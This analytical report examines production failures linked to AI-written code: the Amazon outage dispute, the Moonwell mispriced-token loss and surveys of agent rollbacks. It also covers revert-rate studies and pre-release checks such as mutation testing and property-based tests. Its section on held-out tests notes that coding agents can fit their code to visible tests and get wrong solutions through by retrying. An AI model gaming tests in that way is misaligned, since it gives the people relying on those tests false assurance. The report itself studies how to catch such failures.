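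Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CNBC had also seen the internal documents. The public evidence doesn't show whether the deletion was an attempt to hide an embarrassing finding or a correction of a claim that did not hold up.

Amazon published a rebuttal the same week, saying that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far. That is hard to accept in full, because the engineer was acting on the tool's advice, though better limits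 on the damage would have helped wherever the advice came from.

The note and Amazon's rebuttal contradict each other less than they seem to. A change that a person writes on an AI's advice is "AI-assisted" even though it contains no AI-written code. The note also described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the rebuttal covers outages that happened within about a week and doesn't address how many of the earlier incidents involved AI.

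Neither document, as far as is publicly known, lists the tests or reviews that the faulty changes had passed or explains how Amazon reversed them. The case is therefore much weaker evidence about automated checks than Anthropic's postmortem. Amazon attributed a separate incident at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, which involved its AI coding tool Kiro, to misconfigured access controls.

The Financial Times also reported that senior engineers at Amazon would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

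But Amazon does seem to have tightened its rules for important systems. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the aim was to add "controlled friction" while the company worked on longer-term safeguards. In these accounts, whether a change needs extra review depends on the system it affects. Such a rule can apply equally to human and AI-written changes, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial.

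### A token priced at $1.12

Moonwell is a blockchain lending service where customers borrow cryptocurrency using other cryptocurrency as collateral, and programs manage the loans automatically. In February 2026, a faulty price in one of these programs left Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a human contributor's pull request, which listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

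The program needed the dollar price of a token called cbETH, which was worth about 1.12 ether. Ether was trading at about $1,960, so the right price was 1.12 × $1,960, or about $2,200. The code left out the multiplication and reported $1.12. Cryptocurrency developers call a source of prices an oracle, which is different from an oracle in testing.

When a loan's collateral no longer covers the debt, Moonwell lets outsiders repay some of the debt and take collateral in return. At the faulty price of $1.12 per cbETH, sound loans seemed to have almost no collateral. Outsiders took 1,096 cbETH, which was worth about $2.4 million but counted as about $1,200. Many borrowers lost most or all of their cbETH collateral, and Moonwell was left with debts that had no collateral.

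Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy said that an automated test should catch this kind of error whoever wrote the code, but that Moonwell had no test of whether the price was plausible. A very simple test could have required the price of cbETH to be at least half that of ether. Protos doesn't list the checks that the change passed.

Moonwell's monitoring detected the wrong price, and the team set strict limits on new borrowing and deposits. However, the team could not stop outsiders from taking collateral from existing loans. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days and could not be bypassed.

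### The same pattern in ordinary outages

In failures with a publicly documented cause, the checks had usually left out a condition that occurs in normal use. Anthropic's caching bug appeared only in sessions that resumed after a long break, and Moonwell's error would have been obvious to anyone who compared the result with a real price. More checks of the same kind would have added little, since the caching change had already passed at least six.

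Several large outages followed the same pattern with no reported AI involvement. paddo reviews four sets of incidents from October 2025 to February 2026 in which a configuration change, a data change or an automated process exposed a defect in existing software. At Amazon Web Services, two copies of a program that updates internet addresses ran at the same time, and one deleted an address that the other had just made live. At Microsoft, a customer's valid settings passed through two versions of a control system and triggered a dormant bug. The company released changes in stages but had no test that covered both versions together.

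*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) warns against blaming a language model for every outage, noting that the published cause of the Amazon failure was an automation defect. In November 2026, a fix that Microsoft had shipped in July brought down Outlook and Teams. The fix contained a bug that appeared only under a particular kind of load. But *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) notes that Microsoft ruled out any role for AI agents.

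### Did an AI write the faulty code?

Of the failures described here in detail, only Moonwell's has a public record that names an AI as an author of the faulty change. But the co-author credit doesn't show who left out the multiplication, or whether the contributor had asked for the price to be calculated that way. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states the cause in its headline more definitely than this evidence allows. Its summary of the incident is labelled "AI generated". Two earlier pricing failures, in October and November 2025, had left Moonwell with about $5.4 million in bad debt. Protos links those failures to market disruption and to a hack of another service.

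Anthropic's postmortem doesn't state who or what wrote any of the three changes. The company told Nolan that AI generates 70% to 90% of its code, so an AI may well have written at least part of the caching change, but the same is true of the changes Anthropic releases that work.

Even if we knew that an AI wrote a failed change, we would learn little about whether AI made the failure more likely. Suppose an AI writes 80% of a company's changes. If its changes are faulty as often as people's, it will write 80% of the faulty ones. If they are faulty twice as often, it will write 89% (1.6 out of 1.8). A single failure is therefore almost as likely to be AI-written in the first case as in the second. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need to identify the author of about 140 failures to tell the two cases apart.

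Few companies record which AI-generated changes passed every check and then failed in production, and fewer publish those records. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes an AI code reviewer, told Nolan that companies can easily measure how much more code they produce with AI, but not what that code later causes. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had experienced outages as a result of AI code. Hardly any of those outages have a public postmortem that would let an outsider check the cause.

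## How often are AI changes rolled back, and is AI the cause?

With so few public postmortems, estimates of how often AI changes fail come from surveys, companies' internal records and the histories of open-source projects. Many of these sources count "rollbacks", a word that covers four different events:

| Event | At the online shop | What a published rate usually counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting merged code | A developer undoes the edit that added the discount | Share of merged changes |
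| Returning a live release to an earlier version | The shop puts last week's version of its website back online | Share of releases |
| Withdrawing an AI agent | The shop switches off its support chatbot, for an hour or for good | Share of companies that have ever done so |
| Abandoning an AI project | The shop gives up on having a chatbot | Share of projects or companies |

These events often happen separately. A developer may revert an edit before it reaches any customer, and an operations team can restore an earlier version of the software without changing the shared code. Published rates also differ widely. In a survey by the communications company Sinch, 74% of companies had withdrawn an AI agent, while Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of organisations reported a failed AI project or a negative return. Both results could be right, and they differ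 partly because a company may withdraw an agent, repair it and bring it back.

### Agents that passed evaluation and then failed customers

Half of the 157 organisations that VentureBeat surveyed in June 2026 had released an AI agent or feature in the past year that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. A quarter had done so more than once. The share that had done so at least once was just under half in July, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports 61% for August.

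The rise may come entirely from a change in the denominator. The June and July figures are shares of all the organisations surveyed, while the August figure covers only those that run evaluations before release. An organisation without evaluations cannot have released an agent that passed one, so leaving them out raises the percentage. In June, 17% of organisations had no dedicated evaluation tools. If the same share of August's respondents ran no evaluations, the August figure of 61% would be equivalent to 51% of all respondents (0.61 × 0.83), almost exactly the June result.

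The samples are also weak evidence of a trend. Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. A larger share of August's 140 respondents had the final say on AI purchases than in July (53% against 44%). Even random samples of this size would have a margin of error of about ±8 points.

None of the three figures is a failure rate per change. If a company makes *n* changes to its agents in a year, and each has an independent chance *p* of failing a customer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance reaches 50% when *p* is 3.4% for a company that makes 20 changes, and when *p* is 0.35% for one that makes 200.

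The June survey suggests that some organisations have much more trouble than others. If all of them had faced the same risk, and half had at least one failure, about 15% would have had two or more, but 25% did. The organisations with repeated failures may test their agents badly or change them more often.

### Withdrawn agents and replaced models

The 74% figure comes from Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026). In early 2026, Sinch surveyed 2,527 directors, vice presidents and top executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in ten countries. An independent panel company recruited the respondents. CX Dive reports that nearly a third of organisations named exposure of customer data as the leading cause of a rollback, 22% named hallucination or brand risk, and 16% could not work out what had gone wrong.

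TechRadar describes the 74% as a share of organisations, but CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* describes it as a share of those that had released an agent. The difference matters because Sinch's survey included companies that were only planning to use AI with customers, and just 62% of respondents' organisations had agents live. If CXM is right, the share of all the organisations could be as low as 46% (0.74 × 0.62). If TechRadar is right, at least 12% of the organisations (74% − 62%) must have withdrawn an agent and had none running at the time of the survey.

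The results also vary widely by country. Sinch found that 90% of French organisations had withdrawn an agent, while 38% of British leaders reported no rollbacks. Companies in both countries can buy the same models, so the gap probably reflects company policy, or what respondents count as a rollback, at least as much as agent quality.

Organisations with mature governance had a higher rollback rate, 81%. TechRadar reports the view that rollbacks are a sign of strong governance, since a company that watches its agents closely will find more faults. That is plausible, but such companies may also run more agents and so have more chances to withdraw one. In this rate, a company that paused one of its 20 agents for an hour counts the same as one that permanently shut down its only agent.

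*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey about a different kind of reversal, in which a company replaces a model and then goes back to the old one. In the previous year, 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a live AI system while keeping the application around it. Of these, 55% found that the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the original model.

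VentureBeat combined those two answers, so the share that went back is unknown, but it is at most 45% of the companies that swapped, or 21% of all respondents' companies. Going back doesn't necessarily mean the new model is worse. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and a new one may just act differently.

### What engineering leaders report about AI-written code

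According to Stokel-Walker, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% reported a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. All the respondents worked at large US or UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases, so the result doesn't describe software companies in general.

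Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) reports a similar figure from a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders. One in four respondents said AI-generated code had directly caused a complete outage at their organisation.

The published results don't include a baseline for comparison, such as the share of the same organisations that had an incident linked to code written by people. That share would probably also be high at large companies. A company that releases 2,000 AI-written changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident even if only one change in 1,200 causes one. The answers also depend on what a leader remembers and is willing to call "linked" to AI. The dispute over Amazon's outages showed that people with access to the same internal records can disagree about whether AI was involved in that sense.

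New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) does ask for a comparison with the past. One heading reads "78% more incidents", but 78% is the share of leaders who report more incidents, and the increase could be any size. Most respondents also rate AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review. Leaders could sensibly give both answers if their teams now release many more changes.

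Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production after passing quality checks. But this figure comes from a survey of 200 leaders in operations and reliability, and few companies track all their AI-generated code closely enough to know the actual rate. Debugging also covers much more than rollbacks. An engineer may investigate a piece of code and find that the fault is elsewhere.

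Undo and Lightrun sell debugging tools, Qodo sells code review and New Relic sells monitoring, so all four benefit if customers worry about AI-written code. Jitterbit, which published the reassuring figure, benefits if customers trust AI automation. The companies chose which questions to ask, though they may have reported the answers accurately.

### DORA's findings on unstable delivery

DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery, measures the results of releases in general. Its change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail. In 2024, DORA added a second measure of instability, the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025). Neither is exactly a rollback rate, because a team can repair a failed release with a new fix instead of returning to the old version.

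In DORA's 2025 survey, greater use of AI was associated with less stable delivery, as it had been in earlier research. DORA's explanation is that AI increases the volume of changes, which causes instability in teams without strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback (Google Cloud, 2025). If so, a team's delivery could become less stable even if its AI-written changes were no worse than its earlier ones.

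The survey cannot test that explanation against others very well. Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 95% of respondents used AI, which left few non-users for comparison. The analysis mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a team under pressure to deliver might use more AI and also take more risks. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster, and that stability comes second.

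DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI uses a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). For a team that deploys 100 times a month, that is one more failed deployment each month. This cost-benefit model doesn't compare AI-written changes with human-written ones. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) sums up the report's message as a warning that AI without good engineering scales a company's existing problems.

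7ynk3r also cites a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a nearly 60% rise in monthly incidents. The 242% figure is probably not independent evidence, because it matches one in Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Faros, which sells software that measures engineering work, bases its results on two years of records from 22,000 developers. Records are better evidence than recollection, but these figures describe whole teams as their use of AI grew and don't separate AI-written changes from the rest.

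The figures are also hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their old level while monthly incidents rose to only 1.6 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that developers merged 16% more. The figures probably cover different teams or average them differently, so they aren't enough to conclude that a pull request is now 3.4 times as likely to cause an incident.

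Conditions may also have changed during 2026. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, analysed 22 million runs from August. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that success rates on the main shared versions of projects' code had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were repairing broken versions sooner. These results don't show whether live systems became more reliable, but they suggest that surveys from early 2026 may describe an unusually bad period.

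### Revert rates for AI and human changes

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) drew on 3.52 million changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. The researchers had better data than most because Google's tools record whether an AI or a person produced each piece of code as it is written. For changes in C++, a language common in performance-sensitive software, they compared what happened before and after merging.

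Before they were merged, AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve. After the merge, developers reverted them about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Tran and colleagues infer that Google's checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors. They didn't adjust these ratios for other differences between the changes, and they don't claim to have measured AI's effect on quality.

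In open-source projects, Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared commits by three coding agents with other commits in the same projects:

| Changes by | AI changes reverted | Human changes reverted | AI rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various AI tools, C++ at Google (Tran and colleagues) | Not published | Not published | About 0.9 |
| Claude Code (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 |
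| Aider (Khosravani and Mockus) | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.18 |
| OpenHands (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 |

Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands does worse because people use it heavily in new projects, where experimental commits are common. But the human commits come from the same projects, so this explanation works only if people gave the agent more of the experimental work.

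As in the study of mocks, the "human" group contains some AI-written code. A search for Claude Code's own account found only 3.3% of the commits that several methods combined attributed to it. Mislabelled commits make the two groups look more alike than they are. If a quarter of the commits labelled human in the Claude Code comparison were AI-written and had the same 1.1% revert rate as Claude Code's, the true human rate would be about 1.8% instead of 1.6%.

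For bugs that people later fixed, the study also checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Agents had made it only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as their share of commits would predict. This is some evidence against agents introducing more bugs, but the count leaves out bugs that an agent both introduced and fixed. There may be many of those, since *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that agents wrote, on average, 87% of the commits added to fixes that agents had opened.

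A revert rate depends heavily on which changes are counted. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes an automated review system whose changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. The system handles only changes that score as low-risk, so both rates would probably be low however good or bad its reviews were.

In the other trial, authors reviewed their own AI-generated changes with help from an AI tool. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports a revert rate of 0.33%, against a usual 0.17%, but Meta attributed no defects to the trial. People also revert code for other reasons, such as a change of plan, so a doubled revert rate doesn't necessarily mean twice as many faults. The increase is still a warning sign, because weaker review could have let more faults through.

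### Does AI make the difference?

Revert rates describe only merged changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. A group of changes that starts out worse can look better after merging if it is screened more strictly. Suppose 20% of AI changes and 10% of human changes start out broken, and the checks stop 95% of the broken AI changes but only 85% of the broken human ones, perhaps because reviewers are more suspicious of AI code. If every sound change passes, 1.2% of the merged AI changes are broken, compared with 1.6% of the human ones. Google's results fit this pattern, since its AI changes had more trouble before merging and fewer reverts afterwards.

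Elsewhere, AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. With less review, more broken AI changes could get through even if AI-written code were as good as human-written code. The cause would then be how people handle AI-written code, which a team can change without giving up AI.

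Size is harder to adjust for. At Google, the median AI-generated change touched 89 lines and the median human one 33. Suppose developers revert 0.5% of small changes and 2% of large ones, whoever wrote them. If 60% of AI changes are large but only 30% of human ones are, the AI revert rate will be 1.4% and the human rate 0.95%. Comparing changes of the same size removes this gap. But if the AI writes 89 lines for a task that a person would complete in 33, the extra size is part of the AI's effect, and the adjustment hides it. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing whether the tasks were the same.

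AI agents and humans usually don't do the same mix of work, because developers decide which tasks to give an agent. In the open-source comparison, bug fixes made up 55% of Claude Code's commits and 42% of human commits in the same projects. The mix can vary even for a single agent. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its engineers to double their output. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, an engineer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase, and 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Faulty code shouldn't lead to more new features, so the rise in bug fixes alone doesn't show that the AI-written code was faulty.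 People who had just used AI were probably busier with everything.

This check compared each author's AI-written pull requests with their others from the same month, which rules out differences in skill between authors. The test is still rough because the data didn't show whether a later fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

Studies of how long code survives have similar problems. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) contrasts two findings on churn, the rate at which developers rewrite code. The company GitClear found more churn after AI tools appeared, while a study of projects with explicit signs of AI use found no significant change. Without such signs, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same years.

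Some projects rewrite everything quickly, so *Will It Survive?* (2026) compares agents' code only with human code in the same project. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and found that developers were about a third less likely to modify lines written by GitHub Copilot than lines written by humans. For OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, it found no clear difference. Code may go unmodified because it is sound, or because nobody uses or understands it.

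AI can also cause more incidents by increasing the number of changes, as in the worked example where the volume tripled. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. With 51% more changes, incidents would rise by more than a third even if AI lowered the share of changes that cause an incident from 1% to 0.9%.

That distinction could reconcile much of the evidence. DORA finds less stable delivery and leaders report more incidents, while the largest direct comparison finds that developers revert AI-generated changes slightly less often than human ones. All of this would follow if AI mainly raises the number of changes. But the revert studies don't rule out worse code, since a fault can do harm for a long time without prompting a revert. For example, developers are unlikely to roll back a release because it is slightly inefficient.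 At Google, relative to the starting point, compute use grew to a level about 5% higher for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people. For memory, the gap was about 8%.

### What a sound comparison would need

A company could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly assigns developers' ordinary tasks to be done with or without AI. Every change would go through the same tests and reviewers, and the reviewers wouldn't know whether the developer had used AI. The company would count results per assigned task, including tasks that were abandoned or refused in review, so that strict screening couldn't make either group look better. It would then follow each merged change for a few months and record reverts, later fixes, incidents and running costs. Someone who didn't know who wrote the change would trace each fault to its source.

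Reverts are so rare that the experiment would have to be large. The company would need about 43,000 changes of each kind to distinguish a revert rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%, with the same 95% standard and 80% chance of success as before. At 10,000 changes a year, that would take more than eight years, and the models would be out of date by then. Studying a more common outcome would require fewer changes. If 10% of changes need a repair within a month, about 3,900 changes of each kind would be enough to detect a rise to 12%.

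A control group that works without AI is also becoming harder to recruit. At Google, AI generated about 69% of new code of known origin in major languages by March 2026, and few companies would ask half their developers to stop using it for a year. A company unwilling to do that could still measure the effect of volume by limiting how many changes some randomly chosen teams release each week, or the effect of review by giving a random half of AI-written changes a second human reviewer.

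## Which checks before release catch what ordinary tests miss?

Several methods can catch broken changes before release by checking conditions that a company's ordinary tests leave out. They can prevent some production failures, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but each method has gaps.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well the tests catch faults. A tool creates many mutants, which are copies of the software with one small deliberate fault each, and runs the tests on every mutant. If every test passes on a mutant, the tests would also miss that fault in a real change. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

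Suppose the online shop has corrected its discount function, so that it gives 10% off orders over $100 only once per customer:

```
def price(total, had_discount):
    return total * 0.9 if total > 100 and not had_discount else total
```

A tool could plant these four faults in it:

| Planted fault | First order of $150 (should cost $135) | First order of $100 (should cost $100) | Repeat order of $150 (should cost $150) |
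|---|---|---|---|
| "Over $100" becomes "$100 or more" | $135 | **$90** | $150 |
| 10% becomes 11% | **$133.50** | $100 | $150 |
| The comparison is reversed | **$150** | $100 | $150 |
| The once-per-customer condition is gone | $135 | $100 | **$135** |

The wrong prices are in bold. The shop's original test, a single $150 order, catches two of the four faults. Adding the $100 order and the repeat order catches the other two. Line coverage was 100% from the start, so it could not have shown that either test was missing.

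The agent's first version never had the once-per-customer condition, so the tool can't remove it and only three of the faults are possible. The $150 and $100 tests catch all three, which gives a perfect mutation score, but the function still gives the discount to everyone every time. Mutation testing can reveal existing code that the tests don't check well, but it can't reveal that code is missing.

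The method also takes a lot of computing, because each mutant needs its own test run. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), Google ran more than 500 million tests a day to check 60,000 changes. Running the same tests on ten mutants of each change would have added another 5 billion test runs. Google therefore mutates only the lines that a change touches, and skips lines such as logging statements, where a fault rarely matters.

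*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied almost 15 million mutants at Google, which are small faults deliberately added to code to see whether tests catch them. During code review, developers see up to seven uncaught mutants per file, and at most one per line. Between sending a change for review and merging it, the typical developer who saw mutants edited one additional block of test code, while the typical developer who saw only coverage edited none. Files with a longer history of mutants also had fewer uncaught ones in new changes. Projects chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may come from teams that already cared more about testing. The researchers also examined past high-priority faults and concluded that mutation testing would have pointed to the missing tests when the faults were introduced.

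Meta uses language models to plant more specific faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model reads about a past privacy bug and plants a similar one in a copy of other code. If the existing tests miss it, the model writes a test that passes on the real code and fails on the faulty copy. From 10,795 classes (units of code), the system produced 571 such tests. Nearly half of them, 277, ran only lines that existing tests already ran, so a team that judged tests by line coverage would have thrown them away. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, although they thought only about a third were relevant to privacy.

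Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can catch them. Foster and colleagues checked 381 of Meta's mutants by hand and found that 36% were of this kind. In many of these, the model had only added a comment announcing a bug.

Meta's new tests must pass on the current code, so they miss any mistake it already contains. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how much this matters when a model writes both the code and the tests. They collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models, chosen because few tests exposed the fault. They picked sets of AI-written tests with the highest available mutation score. These tests made the program produce a wrong output for 32% of the faults, but reported a failure for only 1% to 2%. In most of the other cases, the test expected the wrong output,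 because the model had seen the faulty code when it worked out the expected result.

Choosing tests by line or branch coverage gave similar results. Hiding the code from the model when it wrote the expected results raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. Hamidi and colleagues had removed the easy faults, so typical faults are easier to catch than these. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites another reason not to rely on the mutation score alone, which is that a high score predicts the detection of real faults much less well after accounting for the number of tests.

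### Held-out tests and separate authors

A held-out test is one that the author of the change can't see, so the author can't write code to fit it. If someone else wrote the test, it also doesn't automatically repeat the author's misunderstanding. The agent that counted 30 days from the order date would have failed a test written by a colleague who knew that the shop counts from delivery.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compares tests from different sources on the same 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed in SWE-bench Verified tasks. The older tests in the files the agents had edited caught 45.6% of the mutants, the agents' own tests caught 68.1%, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught some mutants that both other sets missed, about 5% of the total. These figures measure how sensitive the tests are to small changes in the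 code, but tests written by a separate author should help most when an agent has misunderstood its task, which the figures don't measure.

The separate test author can also be an AI. The five agents that audited AtCoder's tests for Xie and colleagues never saw the programs they would test. On 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the faults, compared with 93.6% for the official tests when the researchers reran them. The same number of random inputs caught about 11 percentage points less than the official tests. The audit could take its expected outputs from accepted solutions, but a company with a new feature rarely has several correct versions, so its test author has to work out the expected results from the request. If the request is vague, the code author and the test author may well misread it the same way.

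It is less clear whether a different model should write the second round of tests. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had a Claude model write tests for four Python modules, then gave the mutants those tests missed to a "critic" that wrote more tests. When the critic was the same Claude model, it caught 78% of them. An OpenAI critic caught about 18 percentage points more, but one of the 20 runs accounted for much of the gap, and technical failures in one of the set-ups also contributed. Asking for tests aimed at specific gaps seems to have helped more than changing the model.

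Held-out tests also become less useful each time an agent retries. If they miss one wrong solution in ten, an agent that submits ten different wrong solutions has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. A team can limit the number of attempts, or keep a second set of tests that it runs only once, just before release. It can also compare pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) reports both rates for AI agents built from a written specification. An agent that passes nearly all of the visible tests but far fewer of the held-out ones has probably been fitted to the visible tests.

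### Property-based tests

An ordinary test checks one input against its expected result, while a property-based test checks many generated inputs against a rule that should hold for every input. For the discount, one rule could be that no customer gets more than one discounted order. A tool would generate customers with several orders each, and the agent's first version would fail almost immediately. Testing thousands of orders is practical because nobody has to work out the right price for each one.

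Someone has to think of the rule, and the tool has to try the right inputs. If it picks random order totals between $0 and $1,000, to the cent, 100 tries have only about a 0.1% chance of including exactly $100.00. The "$100 or more" fault would almost certainly go undetected unless the programmer told the tool to try values near the limit.

Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, had a language model write the rules. Their system reads a bug report and writes a property-based test that fails on the faulty program across a whole range of inputs. If the test still fails after an agent's patch, the system rejects the patch. They tried this on 396 patches from SWE-bench Verified, all by an agent called SpecRover:

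| Tests written by | Incorrect patches rejected (of 245) | Correct patches rejected (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 (43%) | 19 (13%) |
| OpenHands | 47 (19%) | 15 (10%) |
| SpecRover | 29 (12%) | 4 (3%) |

The last two agents wrote ordinary tests with single examples. SpecRover was checking its own patches, which may partly explain why its tests rejected so few.

AutoCodeSherpa did best, but it still let 140 incorrect patches through. In 53 cases, its test checked only that the program no longer stopped with an error, so any patch that removed the error passed. In another 51, the bug report described what went wrong but not what should happen instead. In most of the rest, the developers' own fix had gone beyond the bug report, and the patch fixed what was reported. Filtering out the patches that failed the check reduced the share of incorrect ones from 62% to 51%. That is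 a worthwhile improvement for about a dollar per bug report, but a team couldn't rely on the check alone to decide which patches to release.

### Comparing the old and new versions

When a change isn't supposed to alter what the software does, a test can compare the new version's output with the old version's. For the leap-year function the agent tidied, comparing the two versions on the years from 1 to 9999 would have found 75 differences, all in century years, even if nobody remembered the rule about centuries.

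Most changes are supposed to alter something, so a person has to decide which differences between the old and new versions are intended. If the shop compares its prices before and after the agent adds the first-order discount, a first order of $150 drops to $135, as it should. A repeat order also drops to $135, and anyone who knows the offer would see that this is wrong. The comparison catches this error only if it includes a repeat order, and it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

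Meta automated this for changes it considers risky. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model infers what a change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants those faults in copies of the old version, writes tests that pass on the old version but fail on the faulty copies, and then runs the tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% when the tests were written without looking at the change.

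Most of these failures came from intended changes or bad tests. Meta used language models and fixed rules to discard the least promising ones, which cut the number people had to review by about 70%. The researchers contacted engineers about 41 of the remaining failures. They asked whether a particular change in behaviour was expected, such as an expression changing from true to false, rather than sending the test code. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures.

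Engineers needed a few minutes to dismiss each false alarm. If each took five minutes, all 33 took less than three hours, a small amount of time for preventing four serious failures. That total excludes the researchers' own work, which included reviewing 600 candidates by hand while developing the system. They don't report how many bugs the system missed, so its catch rate is unknown.

### Testing the tests on known wrong patches

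A team can also judge a test by whether it rejects real mistakes. In *OmniCode*, a benchmark by Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), agents write tests for a bug report. The tests must pass on the correct fix and fail on each of a set of plausible but wrong patches, most of them from other models' failed attempts.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best score in any of the three programming languages, 25.0% on C++. It would have scored 43.8% if the tests had only needed to pass on the correct fix. The extra requirement cut Qwen3-32B's C++ score from 22.7% to 4.5%. The strongest models may be able to do better than these figures, since each task had a $2 budget and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often used it up on the harder languages.

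Wrong patches can contain mistakes that mutation testing can't produce, such as a condition someone forgot to write. A company can collect these patches from changes its reviewers rejected and from its own production failures. Using them requires a correct version for comparison, so the method suits code the company has already fixed better than a feature nobody has built yet. It also helps little with mistakes nobody has made before.

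### AI code review

A language model that reviews a change can compare the code with the request, so it might detect that the discount function doesn't handle repeat customers. It is also quick to set up because nobody has to write tests or rules, but its judgments are often wrong.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports how well an AI judge screened AI-written patches at Meta. Engineers first rated 57 of 244 patches acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The judge then rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches (39%) and 11 of the acceptable ones (19%). Removing the rejected patches lowered the unacceptable share only from 77% to 71%. Engineers could call a patch unacceptable for its style as well as for a fault, so 39% isn't quite a detection rate for bugs.

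A warning is more likely to be right when more of the changes are broken. At Meta, 72 of the judge's 83 rejections were right, because most of the patches were bad. If a company used the same judge on 1,000 changes of which only 50 were broken, the judge would flag about 19 of the broken ones and 183 of the others. About nine in ten warnings would be false, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

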